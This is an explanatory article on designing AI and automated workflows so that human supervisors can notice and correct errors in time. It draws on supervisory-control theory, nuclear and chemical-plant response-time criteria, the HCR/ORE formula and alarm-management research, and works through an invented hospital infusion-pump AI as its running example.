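# Designing AI workflows so that people can intervene before harm occurs

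## What a real chance to intervene consists of

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person able to watch, correct and stop a machine that acts on its own. Engineers have studied it for decades in aircraft, power stations and undersea robots, where machines took over manual work but people remained responsible for the results. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions with tools. An agent can delete a database or place a drug order without human input. If the action is wrong, a person can prevent the harm only by intervening in time.

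In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The idea comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces it to a problem in space flight. Signals between a distant spacecraft and the ground can take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer the craft from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed splitting control between the spacecraft and the ground. People were made supervisors because they would respond too late to steer, and they face the same problem whenever they have to step in.

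*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) gives the supervisor six tasks: planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. *Human control of AI systems* applies this scheme to AI but lists five tasks, because it counts discovery as part of monitoring. Keeping them separate is more useful here, since a person can monitor a screen for an hour without discovering anything. In Sheridan's diagrams, one computer communicates with the supervisor and another runs the process, often with a delay or a narrow channel between them. Everything the supervisor learns about the process or does to it passes through that connection.

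### The five links

To prevent harm, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act, and the action must then take effect. All five steps must be complete by the point of no return, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The time available runs from the start of the fault to that point, and the time required is the total for all five steps.

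Other sources divide the chain slightly differently. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, divides the handling of faults into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. Prognosis deserves a separate step because understanding a fault includes knowing where it leads, and a supervisor who has correctly identified a small error may still not see that it will be a large one in three minutes. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles on safety-critical systems, uses a coarser division, in which an overseer needs "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of what the system is doing) and "causal power" (the ability to change it). Noticing and understanding depend on epistemic access, acting and taking effect depend on causal power, and deciding needs some of each, along with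 the authority to choose.

An invented case illustrates these links. A hospital AI reads a patient's monitor and sets the rate of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug that lowers blood pressure. At time zero, the AI sets the rate several times too high. The pump applies the new rate immediately, and nobody has to confirm it. If nobody corrects the error, the patient suffers lasting harm after 240 seconds. The nurse in charge of both the patient and the AI is at another bed when the rate changes.

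The time available to intervene is 240 seconds, and it starts before anything alerts the nurse. The pump makes no sound because a rate change is routine, and the nurse is not looking at the screen, where a number has changed. The first thing to attract attention may be the blood-pressure alarm, which sounds only after the drug has begun to work and some of the 240 seconds have passed.

Next the nurse has to understand why the blood pressure reading is falling. There are many possible causes, including bleeding, a loose sensor and the illness itself. A nurse who suspects bleeding will examine the patient and leave the pump alone. If the pump's screen shows the current rate but not the previous one, even a nurse who looks at it may see nothing odd.

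Even if the nurse identifies the pump as the cause, they still have to choose between stopping the drug, restoring the old rate and calling a doctor. The patient was receiving the drug for a reason, so stopping it is also risky, and hospital rules may leave that choice to someone else.

To act, a nurse has to reach the pump, unlock it and find the right control. The nurse may also have to disconnect the AI, because otherwise it might set the wrong rate again a few seconds after the nurse corrects it by hand.

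Last, the correction has to work. The drug already in the patient's blood keeps lowering the pressure after the pump stops. Because the correction must take effect by 240 seconds, a nurse who presses stop at 235 seconds has probably not prevented the harm.

### In charge, and unable to prevent anything

The links work in series, and a little arithmetic shows what this implies. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances that the five links succeed in time, each given that the links before it have succeeded. The chance of preventing the harm is their product:

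*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If every link succeeds nine times in ten, *P* is about 0.59, so the supervisor fails about four times in ten even though no single link looks bad. A perfect alarm would raise *p*₁ from 0.9 to 1, but *P* only to about 0.66. If the nurse has no way to override the pump, *p*₄ is zero and so is *P*, however good the alarm and the nurse's training. The links also share the same limited time, so a delay in an early link lowers the chances of success in later ones.

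The Patriot air defence missile system shows how a person can be assigned to supervise a system without being able to do so effectively. Hawley and colleagues report that crews in both Gulf wars used Patriot against ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". The system shot down the missiles, but it also fired on friendly forces an "unacceptable" number of times because it had misclassified what it was tracking. The operators' monitoring did not prevent those shots.

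Part of the explanation is the job that automation leaves to the operator. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers sometimes respond by making the operator keep a log, but an operator can fill in a log without attending to what the entries mean. Operators' understanding suffers because designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the person the remaining tasks, which may not be enough to teach anyone how the process behaves. These general findings about automation do not establish which link failed in any particular Patriot engagement, but they make it hard to attribute the losses to lapses by a few inattentive crews.

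The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the wider pattern two decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. In the classic approach, the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the cases the designers could not handle.

Making a system more reliable does not remove the difficulty and can make it worse. Saghafian and colleagues note that operators then pay less attention to the system and are less able to step in when it fails. Operators also fill the free time with other work. The same review cites driving research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they could take over from an automated car. That figure does not transfer to a hospital ward, but a delay of the same length would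 use up more than a tenth of the nurse's 240 seconds before any diagnosis had begun. The operator remains responsible for the outcome despite being less involved in the process and understanding it less.

### Waiting for consent, or acting unless stopped

What happens if a supervisor does nothing largely determines how many of the five links the supervisor must complete under time pressure. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a scale of levels of automation that engineers still use. In its familiar form, the scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that does everything and ignores the person. The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most for intervention.

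| Level | What the machine does | The infusion if the nurse does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | The old rate continues |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The old rate continues |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The new rate starts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The new rate has already started |

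Up to level 5, the machine acts only with a person's consent. From level 6, it acts unless someone stops it, and from level 7, the person can stop it only after it has begun. The infusion AI described above is at level 7 at best. If it reports a change only when the nurse asks, it is at level 8.

The two arrangements fail in different ways. If the machine acts unless stopped, the nurse must complete every link in time to prevent the harm, and the wrong rate goes ahead if the nurse is absent or distracted. If the machine waits for consent, nothing changes until the nurse approves, and the request itself draws attention to the action. The link most likely to fail is then understanding, because the nurse may approve the wrong rate without checking it. Studies of approval prompts for AI agents directly examine how often people do this.

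Waiting can also cause harm, because a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously high may need the new rate now. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard recommends that automation only suggest a preferred action, which is level 4 and stricter than requiring consent. Air defence has moved toward more automation. Hawley and colleagues argue that threats now approach too fast for crews to manage without it, and a Patriot operator can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a missile engagement. Both positions are reasonable in their own settings, since the FAA recommendation assumes that a person has time to think, and a crew facing an incoming missile does not.

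Level 6 of the scale requires a limited time for a veto but doesn't specify how long, so two seconds and two hours both qualify. A level therefore describes who makes the final decision, and a designer still has to work out whether anyone could make it in time.

It also treats a system as if it had a single level. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The infusion AI automates all four. A hospital could leave the first three automated and require the nurse's consent before the last, which would restore the nurse's control over the pump. But the nurse would then judge the proposed rate from readings that the AI had gathered and interpreted, and an error in those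 readings could mislead both of them. Consent at the last stage protects against a bad decision only to the extent that the person can check the earlier stages independently.

An anaesthesia robot called McSleepy shows how an action-unless-stopped arrangement can supply that view. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes how the robot gives propofol, which makes the patient unconscious, and later a muscle relaxant, which causes paralysis. Paralysis is dangerous if the anaesthetist then cannot get air into the patient's lungs, so the robot leaves an interval between the two drugs. The anaesthetist can use that interval to check a single thing, whether mask ventilation is difficult, and if it is, one click blocks the relaxant before it enters the body.

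### Designs that protect the links

Designers can preserve a person's chance to intervene in several ways, some of which apply before the action starts. An operating limit is a fixed bound on what the machine may do, such as a maximum infusion rate, and it works even if nobody is watching. An approval gate holds an action until a person permits it. A forced pause makes the user wait briefly before confirming, in the hope that they will read the screen. A veto window delays an action for a fixed time, then lets it go ahead unless a person has cancelled it.

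Once the action is under way, an alarm alerts the supervisor to a condition that needs attention. A display shows what the machine is doing, and ideally what it just did and what it will do next. A stop control halts the action, and its designer must also choose a fallback mode, the predefined state that the system enters when it stops. For the pump, this could be no drug at all or the last rate that a person approved. Undo reverses an action that has already happened, as far as possible. The nurse can restore the old infusion rate with a few key presses but can't use the pump to remove the drug already in the patient's blood.

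Several of these designs usually operate together, so somebody has to know which one applies to each function. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends that each automated function come with a declaration of the conditions it requires, its failure modes, its handover plan, the rights to override it and the supervisor accountable for it. For the infusion AI, the declaration would have to name the nurse and state how the nurse, while at another bed, would learn of a wrong rate and correct it within 240 seconds.

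## How much time a person needs and how much the process allows

Nuclear and chemical plants rely partly on people for safety. An operator may have to open a valve by hand during a fire, or stop a pump before a tank overflows. Before engineers count such an action as a safeguard, they compare the time the operator needs with the time available and ask for evidence for both figures. The same comparison can show whether the nurse in the infusion example has a realistic chance of correcting the pump within 240 seconds.

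### Feasible actions and reliable ones

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives US regulatory staff criteria for judging actions that workers take outside the control room during a fire. For example, a plant may want to rely on a worker to reach a valve and turn it by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down.

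Under the criteria, an action is feasible if someone can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can complete it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

To establish whether operators can respond to a fire in time, the plant first calculates how long they have before it causes damage they cannot undo. It then times a crew carrying out the whole response: recognising the fire, finding the right procedure, contacting the worker who will act, collecting tools and protective equipment, walking to the place, operating the equipment and checking that it responded. At least one randomly selected crew has to do this with the minimum staffing the plant allows. If the crew runs out of time, the plant must change the action or protect the equipment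 in another way.

The Commission measures this time from the cue that tells operators to act, whereas the nurse's 240 seconds started when the AI set the wrong rate. If an analyst leaves out the time between the error and the cue, a design can look safe when it isn't.

Even a successful timed demonstration does not prove that workers can reliably act in time during a real fire. They may face smoke, noise, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel, and they may be on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. People also differ in strength, memory and response to pressure. The Commission therefore wants plans to allow extra time, including enough for workers to correct their own mistakes.

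The amount of spare time needed is less settled. An expert panel that met in 2004 suggested that a factor of two would reasonably cover these uncertainties, so an action that took ten minutes in a demonstration would need twenty minutes available. The Commission published the exercise to illustrate how to think about margins and did not make the factor a rule. It also warned that a yes-or-no assessment may be impossible for a complicated action when the time available is tens of minutes at most, a range that includes the nurse's four minutes.

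The test also covers staffing. A plant cannot rely on the same person to fight a fire and to carry out a manual action during it. On the ward, this rule would be grounds for objecting to the infusion design, because the nurse who is supposed to correct the pump is also responsible for the patient at the other bed.

### Deciding what to automate

These criteria apply to existing plants. A designer faces the question earlier, when deciding whether to give a task to an operator or to an automatic control. The American Nuclear Society wrote a standard for this purpose, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1984 edition set criteria for the minimum operator response times used in a plant's safety analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the time intervals in the 1994 edition were chosen to leave a safety margin, so a competent operator should normally need less time. The current edition, ANS's *Time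 Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time limits on manual actions. Tracking matters because a change to the equipment or staffing can make an old measurement wrong.

US regulators once considered requiring more automation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* records a 1982 estimate in which staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful first phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later. They assumed that automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000. They put the cost of the change at $72 million and acknowledged very large uncertainties. In 2000 the staff closed the issue without new requirements because they judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and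 plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern.

That estimate assumed a hundredfold advantage for automation in redundant controls with narrow, fixed functions, such as starting a cooling system. It therefore supports a simple hard-wired limit on the pump's rate, which is much closer to the kind of control the staff had in mind, but not the idea that a second AI would supervise the infusion AI a hundred times better than a nurse.

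### Process safety time

Chemical engineers call the time from the first deviation to the harmful event the process safety time. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give criteria for deciding whether an operator's response may count as an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that works even if the others fail. The three are process-safety consultants, and they based their criteria partly on the industry's published guidelines.

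The operator has only part of the process safety time in which to respond. Bridges and colleagues call this part the maximum allowable response time and usually want it to be no more than half of the total. They also want it to exceed five minutes if the operator can respond from the control room, and ten minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. These are minimums that a designer must provide, not estimates of how long people take.

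Together, the two conditions rule out many human safeguards. A control-room operator cannot be the safeguard against a hazard that develops in less than ten minutes, because half of the process safety time would be less than five minutes. For work in the field, the limit is twenty minutes. The infusion design fails because half of 240 seconds is two minutes.

An action that meets the criteria receives a failure probability of 0.1, which means that engineers expect the operator to fail up to once in every ten demands. They may use this figure without further calculation if four warning statements are all false:

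- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator must respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- Nothing shows the operator whether the action has worked.

If any statement is true, the engineers have to calculate the failure probability from the working conditions or measure it in drills. Bridges and colleagues describe a failure rate of one in ten as near the best that companies achieve for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm, though it may seem high for a trained operator with 15 minutes and written instructions.

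Two of their other conditions bear on AI systems. The first is that the operator's response must be independent of other safeguards. No single failure may disable both, and an operator whose error caused the problem cannot count as the safeguard against it. In the infusion example, the AI and the blood-pressure alarm read the same monitor. If a faulty sensor reports a pressure that is too high, the AI gives too much of the drug and the alarm that should prompt the nurse to respond stays silent. The second condition is that an operator's response earns no credit if the fault is one the operator has never met and must work out from scratch. An AI agent can make mistakes that nobody has written a troubleshooting guide for.

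The evidence for the time limits is weaker than their precision suggests. Bridges and colleagues normally allow ten minutes for diagnosis, or five in a simple process. The ten minutes are best understood as a cautious convention. They come from a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, which implies that operators have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes and a 99% chance with forty. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, a review of methods for estimating human error, experts drew up the handbook's diagnosis curves by consensus, without data. The review also quotes an assessment of the curves as "highly speculative".

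Bridges and colleagues report on 98 drills that three companies ran, covering twelve alarm responses, such as dealing with a high temperature or a loss of acid flow. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes against allowances of 10 to 30 minutes, and every operator succeeded. This is good evidence that the operators knew what to do. However, the person running each drill handed the operator a card announcing the alarm, so the drills did not test whether anyone would have noticed it. There were also few drills for any one alarm. Five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The consultants suggest doubling the observed failure rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero.

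### The chance of responding too late

The criteria so far give a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. A method known as HCR/ORE gives a probability. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for US utilities, developed it from experiments in control-room simulators and published it in 1992. The name combines Human Cognitive Reliability with the Operator Reliability Experiments. Its formula estimates the chance that a crew will not respond in time:

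*P*(no timely response) = 1 − Φ( ln(*T* / *M*) / σ )

*T* is the time left for thinking, which is the time available minus both the delay before the alert and the time needed to carry out the action. *M* is the median response time, so half of all responses are faster. σ is the spread of response times around the median. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value.

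The formula treats the logarithm of the response time as normally distributed because response times are skewed. They cannot be negative, but a few people take several times as long as the median. With a median of 60 seconds and σ of 0.6, about two thirds of responses take between 33 and 109 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 161 seconds. A designer who knows only the median cannot estimate how long the slow responses take.

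To apply the formula to the infusion example, suppose that an alert reaches the nurse 60 seconds after the AI sets the wrong rate, and that stopping the pump takes another 60 seconds, including the walk to the bed and the delay before the stop takes effect. That leaves 120 of the 240 seconds for thinking. The ratio *T*/*M* is then 2, its natural logarithm is 0.69, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.16. About 88% of a normal distribution lies below that value, so the nurse responds too late about 12% of the time.

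| Design | Point of no return | Alert reaches nurse | Time to stop pump | Time for thinking | Chance of responding too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rate starts at once, early alert | 240 s | 60 s | 60 s | 120 s | 12% |
| New rate starts at once, late alert | 240 s | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s | 50% |
| Pump holds the order for 120 s | 360 s | 60 s | 60 s | 240 s | 1% |

Delaying the alert by a minute raises the miss rate from 12% to 50%, because a nurse who thinks at the median speed then finishes exactly at the point of no return. The action is still feasible, and a single timed demonstration could easily succeed despite that miss rate. Even the early alert leaves a thin margin by nuclear standards. The nurse has 180 seconds from the alert and typically needs 120, a ratio of 1.5, while the expert panel suggested 2.

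Holding the order for 120 seconds before the pump applies it moves the point of no return from 240 to 360 seconds. The nurse then has 240 seconds to think, and the miss rate falls to about 1%. But the hold helps only if the pump announces the order when the AI issues it. A blood-pressure alarm can't sound in response to the order during the hold, because none of the extra drug has entered the patient and the blood pressure has not changed. If that alarm is the only alert, and sounds 60 seconds after the drug starts to flow, it reaches the nurse at 180 seconds. The nurse again has 120 seconds to think, and the miss rate is again 12%. How long the hold should be depends on how much waiting would harm the patient.

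We can also solve the formula for the thinking time needed to meet a target miss rate. With σ at 0.6, a miss rate of 10% requires about 2.2 times the median thinking time, 1% requires 4 times, and 0.1% requires 6.4 times. For the nurse, these are roughly 130, 240 and 380 seconds.

### How far to trust the formula

The Operator Reliability Experiments of the 1980s observed professional crews in simulators of their own plants. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, count six plants, 117 kinds of crew-plant interaction, and more than 1,000 data points. Idaho National Laboratory counts eight plants. With either count, the data are a much firmer basis than expert consensus. When time was short in the experiments, the chance of a response was strongly related to the time available.

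The measured times varied greatly with the task. Crews needed a median of about 16 seconds to shut down a pressurised-water reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown failed, a simple action that they rehearse often. Isolating a faulty steam generator after one of its tubes burst took about 500 seconds on average, and the medians behind that average ranged from 220 to 1,021 seconds. A median from one site can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when trained professionals are doing nominally the same job.

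The spread is uncertain too. For responses that crews should make as soon as a cue appears, the average σ in pressurised-water reactors was 0.57, with a 5th percentile of 0.26 and a 95th percentile of 0.88. The infusion example uses 0.6, which is close to that average and gives a miss rate of 12% with an early alert. That miss rate would be 0.4% if σ were 0.26 and 22% if it were 0.88. The median matters as much. If the nurse's median is 90 seconds instead of 60, the miss rate is 32% with an early alert and about 5% even with the hold.

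None of these values comes from nurses, and guessing them is risky. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) notes that, apart from a few prompt actions, even reactor crews are unlikely to have a good sense of how long they take to respond. A hospital that wants to use the formula has to time its own staff, on its own pumps, while they do their other work.

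The same evaluation identifies several deeper problems. The simulator data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how well the lognormal curve fits them. The method does not adjust for the stress of a real accident. It also treats the time available as known, although the moment at which harm becomes unavoidable is often uncertain. In the infusion example, suppose the nurse has 60 seconds to think with half of the patients and 180 seconds with the other half. The average is still 120 seconds, but the miss rates are 50% and about 3%, which average to 27%, more than double the rate when every patient allows 120 seconds. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, address this problem in a later nuclear method by estimating distributions for both the time available and the time required.

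The formula's most important limitation is that it counts only slowness as failure. It assumes that the crew will eventually reach the right diagnosis, and analysts have to separately estimate mistakes in carrying out the action. Boring and Gertman therefore warn against reading the result as a full probability of human error, and consider the method too optimistic when time is not the main constraint. If 5% of nurses would wrongly attribute the problem to bleeding and never look at the pump, the design with the hold would fail about 6% of the time, compared with the 1% given by the formula alone. A longer hold would barely reduce that rate, because those nurses would spend the extra time examining the patient.

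HCR/ORE also has a more cautious curve for quick first assessments, which includes mistakes in execution. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this curve gives a failure probability of 0.5 when the thinking time is twice the median, and reaches its minimum of 0.01 only at ten times the median. On that curve, the early-alert design fails half the time, and the hold reduces this to about one in ten. None of these doubts changes the ranking of the three designs, but the claim that a two-minute hold makes the nurse 99% reliable is no longer justified.

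### Assumed and measured response times

Designers sometimes assume, without measuring, that a trained person will react at once. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case. Its MCAS flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, and Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and counter any unwanted activation. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

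In a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, that fault also produced a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing instruments, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The test had left out the conditions most likely to slow a pilot down. Nuclear regulators try to allow for this weakness in demonstrations by adding extra time.

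A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the design assumption allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. A 2012 simulator session should have cast doubt on that assumption, because one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. One pilot in one session cannot establish a median, but a test pilot is unlikely to be among the slowest to respond. A single timely response was also not enough, because MCAS, like an infusion AI left connected, could act again after a correction.

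Research on automated cars provides far more measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The overall average was a little under three seconds, but averages from individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking at another task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

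The last two findings suggest that typical experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, because participants know that something is going to happen. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The slowest times do not show how drivers would behave in danger, since these drivers had no reason to hurry, but they do show that an average of three seconds would be a misleading design figure. Studies also usually measure takeover time only up to the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or the brake, which can happen before the driver understands what is on the road.

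Neither case gives a number that a hospital or a software company could adopt. Designers should treat a response time measured with a single, expected alert as a lower bound, and give the slowest responses more attention than the average.

### When the machine acts in seconds

An AI agent can issue a command that deletes a database in less time than it takes a person to read the command. Idaho National Laboratory lists standard times from the Keystroke-Level Model, a method from human-computer interaction research: 1.35 seconds to prepare mentally for a simple action, 1.10 seconds to point a mouse at a target and 0.20 seconds to press a button. These add up to a rough minimum of 2.7 seconds for a person to click "stop" if they are already watching, know that the command is wrong and have a hand on the mouse.

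Suppose that a deletion becomes irreversible ten seconds after the agent starts it. The command takes one second to appear on the supervisor's screen, and clicking "stop" takes three, which leaves six seconds to think. If the supervisor needs a median of 20 seconds to read the command and realise that it will delete the wrong database, the formula gives a miss rate of about 98% with σ at 0.6. Training might halve the median to 10 seconds, but the supervisor would still be too late about 80% of the time. Lowering the miss rate to 1% would then require 40 seconds to think. These inputs are invented, but no plausible change to them would allow the supervisor to stop the deletion reliably.

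A person can intervene until the harm becomes irreversible, which may be well after the agent acts. An agent can order a payment in a second, but if the bank settles it the next morning and accepts cancellations until then, a person has hours to cancel it. An email may leave no time, because the recipient may read it immediately. An agent with many tools will have some that allow hours and others that allow no time, so its designer has to estimate separately for each kind of action when the harm becomes irreversible.

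How fast an agent acts also matters. If it takes a consequential action every 10 seconds and a person needs a minute to understand each one, it would take six people doing nothing else to keep up. A single supervisor would fall further behind with each action, and the time to intervene in later ones would run out before the supervisor had looked at them. The calculation for a single fault is then too optimistic, much as it is for an operator facing many alarms at once.

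When only a few seconds are available, better alerts and faster supervisors cannot make human intervention reliable, so the designer has to change the process. A veto window delays the point of no return, as the hold did for the infusion. An approval gate removes the deadline for preventing the action, though the person may still approve something harmful. If the work cannot wait for either, an operating limit or an automatic block that acts as fast as the agent has to provide the protection, and the safety case should not count the human supervisor as a safeguard against that harm.

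## Alarms and displays that let a supervisor notice and understand

The response-time formula assumes that the operator notices the alert and eventually diagnoses the problem correctly. In practice, an operator can miss an alert among hundreds of others, or notice it and misread the situation. Both problems occurred at a Welsh oil refinery in 1994, where operators had hours to act but did not prevent an accident.

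### Too many alarms to act on

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several processing units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the explosion to a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid into a vessel with no outlet. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, where a pipe failed.

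According to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), two of the operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens lacked a process overview that might have shown what the alarms had in common. A display comparing flow into and out of the vessel could have exposed the false valve reading. Better alarms might still not have been enough, because HSE also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

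An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives an example in which a flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes.

The usual benchmark is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide's best-known limits are an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes per operator in steady running, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Vendors sometimes publish looser figures. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, which sells control systems, has a target of one or two alarms every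 ten minutes and an action limit of three.

At the EEMUA limits, an operator has ten minutes for each alarm in steady running and about one minute after an upset. Bridges and colleagues normally allow ten minutes for a diagnosis, so even a plant that meets the limit can't expect its operators to diagnose every alarm separately during an upset. At Milford Haven, the alarm rate was about 25 times the limit.

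Some plants exceed the limits on ordinary days. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day, two to three times the steady-running limit. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, also reports that the number reached 8,500 during one incident, or 12 a minute. HPOG expects operators in an emergency to abandon the alarm list when as few as ten alarms arrive a minute. Ignoring a list that nobody could read is sensible, but the operator then misses the important alarm too.

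### Fewer alarms, with a response for each

The first remedy is to remove alarms that do not call for action. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. A message that a pump has started normally fails this test and belongs in a log. A blood-pressure alarm that leaves the nurse 60 seconds for a two-minute response also fails, even though the danger is real.

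A few faulty or badly set alarms often cause most of the alarm activity. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of it. One went off 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes, which by itself nearly reached the EEMUA limit for steady running. After the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, the average rate fell by 26% from one a minute, but it was still more than seven times the limit.

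The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the plant. An alarm that calls for no action may still carry information, such as which pump stopped first. Designers can move that information to a display that operators can check when they need it.

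Ranking helps the operator choose among the alarms that remain. ABB, another vendor, quotes EEMUA's recommended split as 5% high priority and 15% medium, with the rest low. A high-priority label is useful only if it is rare. Grouping reduces the number of alarms further by reporting a common condition once. If a power failure stops twelve pumps, a single alarm for the lost supply is more useful than twelve alarms for low flow. *Principles for alarm systems design* describes such aggregated alarms, which combine several basic alarms to show the state of a process. The designer has to make sure that the grouped alarm doesn't hide a thirteenth pump that fails at the same time for another reason.

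Even with well-designed alarms and displays, an operator may still fail to take the correct action. HSE's *Control systems* puts the chance of this at one in ten for a well-designed system, the same figure that Bridges and colleagues use. HSE accepts that one in a hundred may be achievable, but nothing better, where a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them.

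### An experiment with an alarm flood

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested some of these remedies on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. A second had ranked alarms, a third also had its procedures on screen, and a fourth also had advice from an AI system that diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to fix it.

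Each participant handled three faults. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the results, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. The models gave these estimates of the chance of success in the flood:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
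|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The results of both models favour ranking. In a direct comparison of the first two groups, people with ranked alarms also made fewer errors during the flood, although the number of alarms did not differ significantly. Ranking seems to have helped people choose where to look. However, the researchers ran about thirty such comparisons between these two groups, so we would expect one or two to look significant by chance.

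The models give different results on whether AI advice helped. This may be partly because the regression uses a single coefficient for the four groups, as if each were one equal step up from the last, which pushes its estimates toward steady improvement. The direct comparison between the third and fourth groups found no significant difference in errors during the flood, but AI advice did speed up responses to the two easier faults.

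The number of alarms was the best predictor of error in the Bayesian network and the second best in the regression, after the scenario. This does not prove that extra alarms caused the errors, because mishandling a fault sets off more alarms, and the hardest fault was also the one with the alarm flood. Reaction time, meaning how soon participants first touched the controls, did not predict error in either model.

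Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the same experiment in a second paper, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. They report that a supervisor advised participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed to do so during the flood. Telling people to ignore an alarm is evidently weak protection while the alarm is still sounding.

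### Alerts before the alarm

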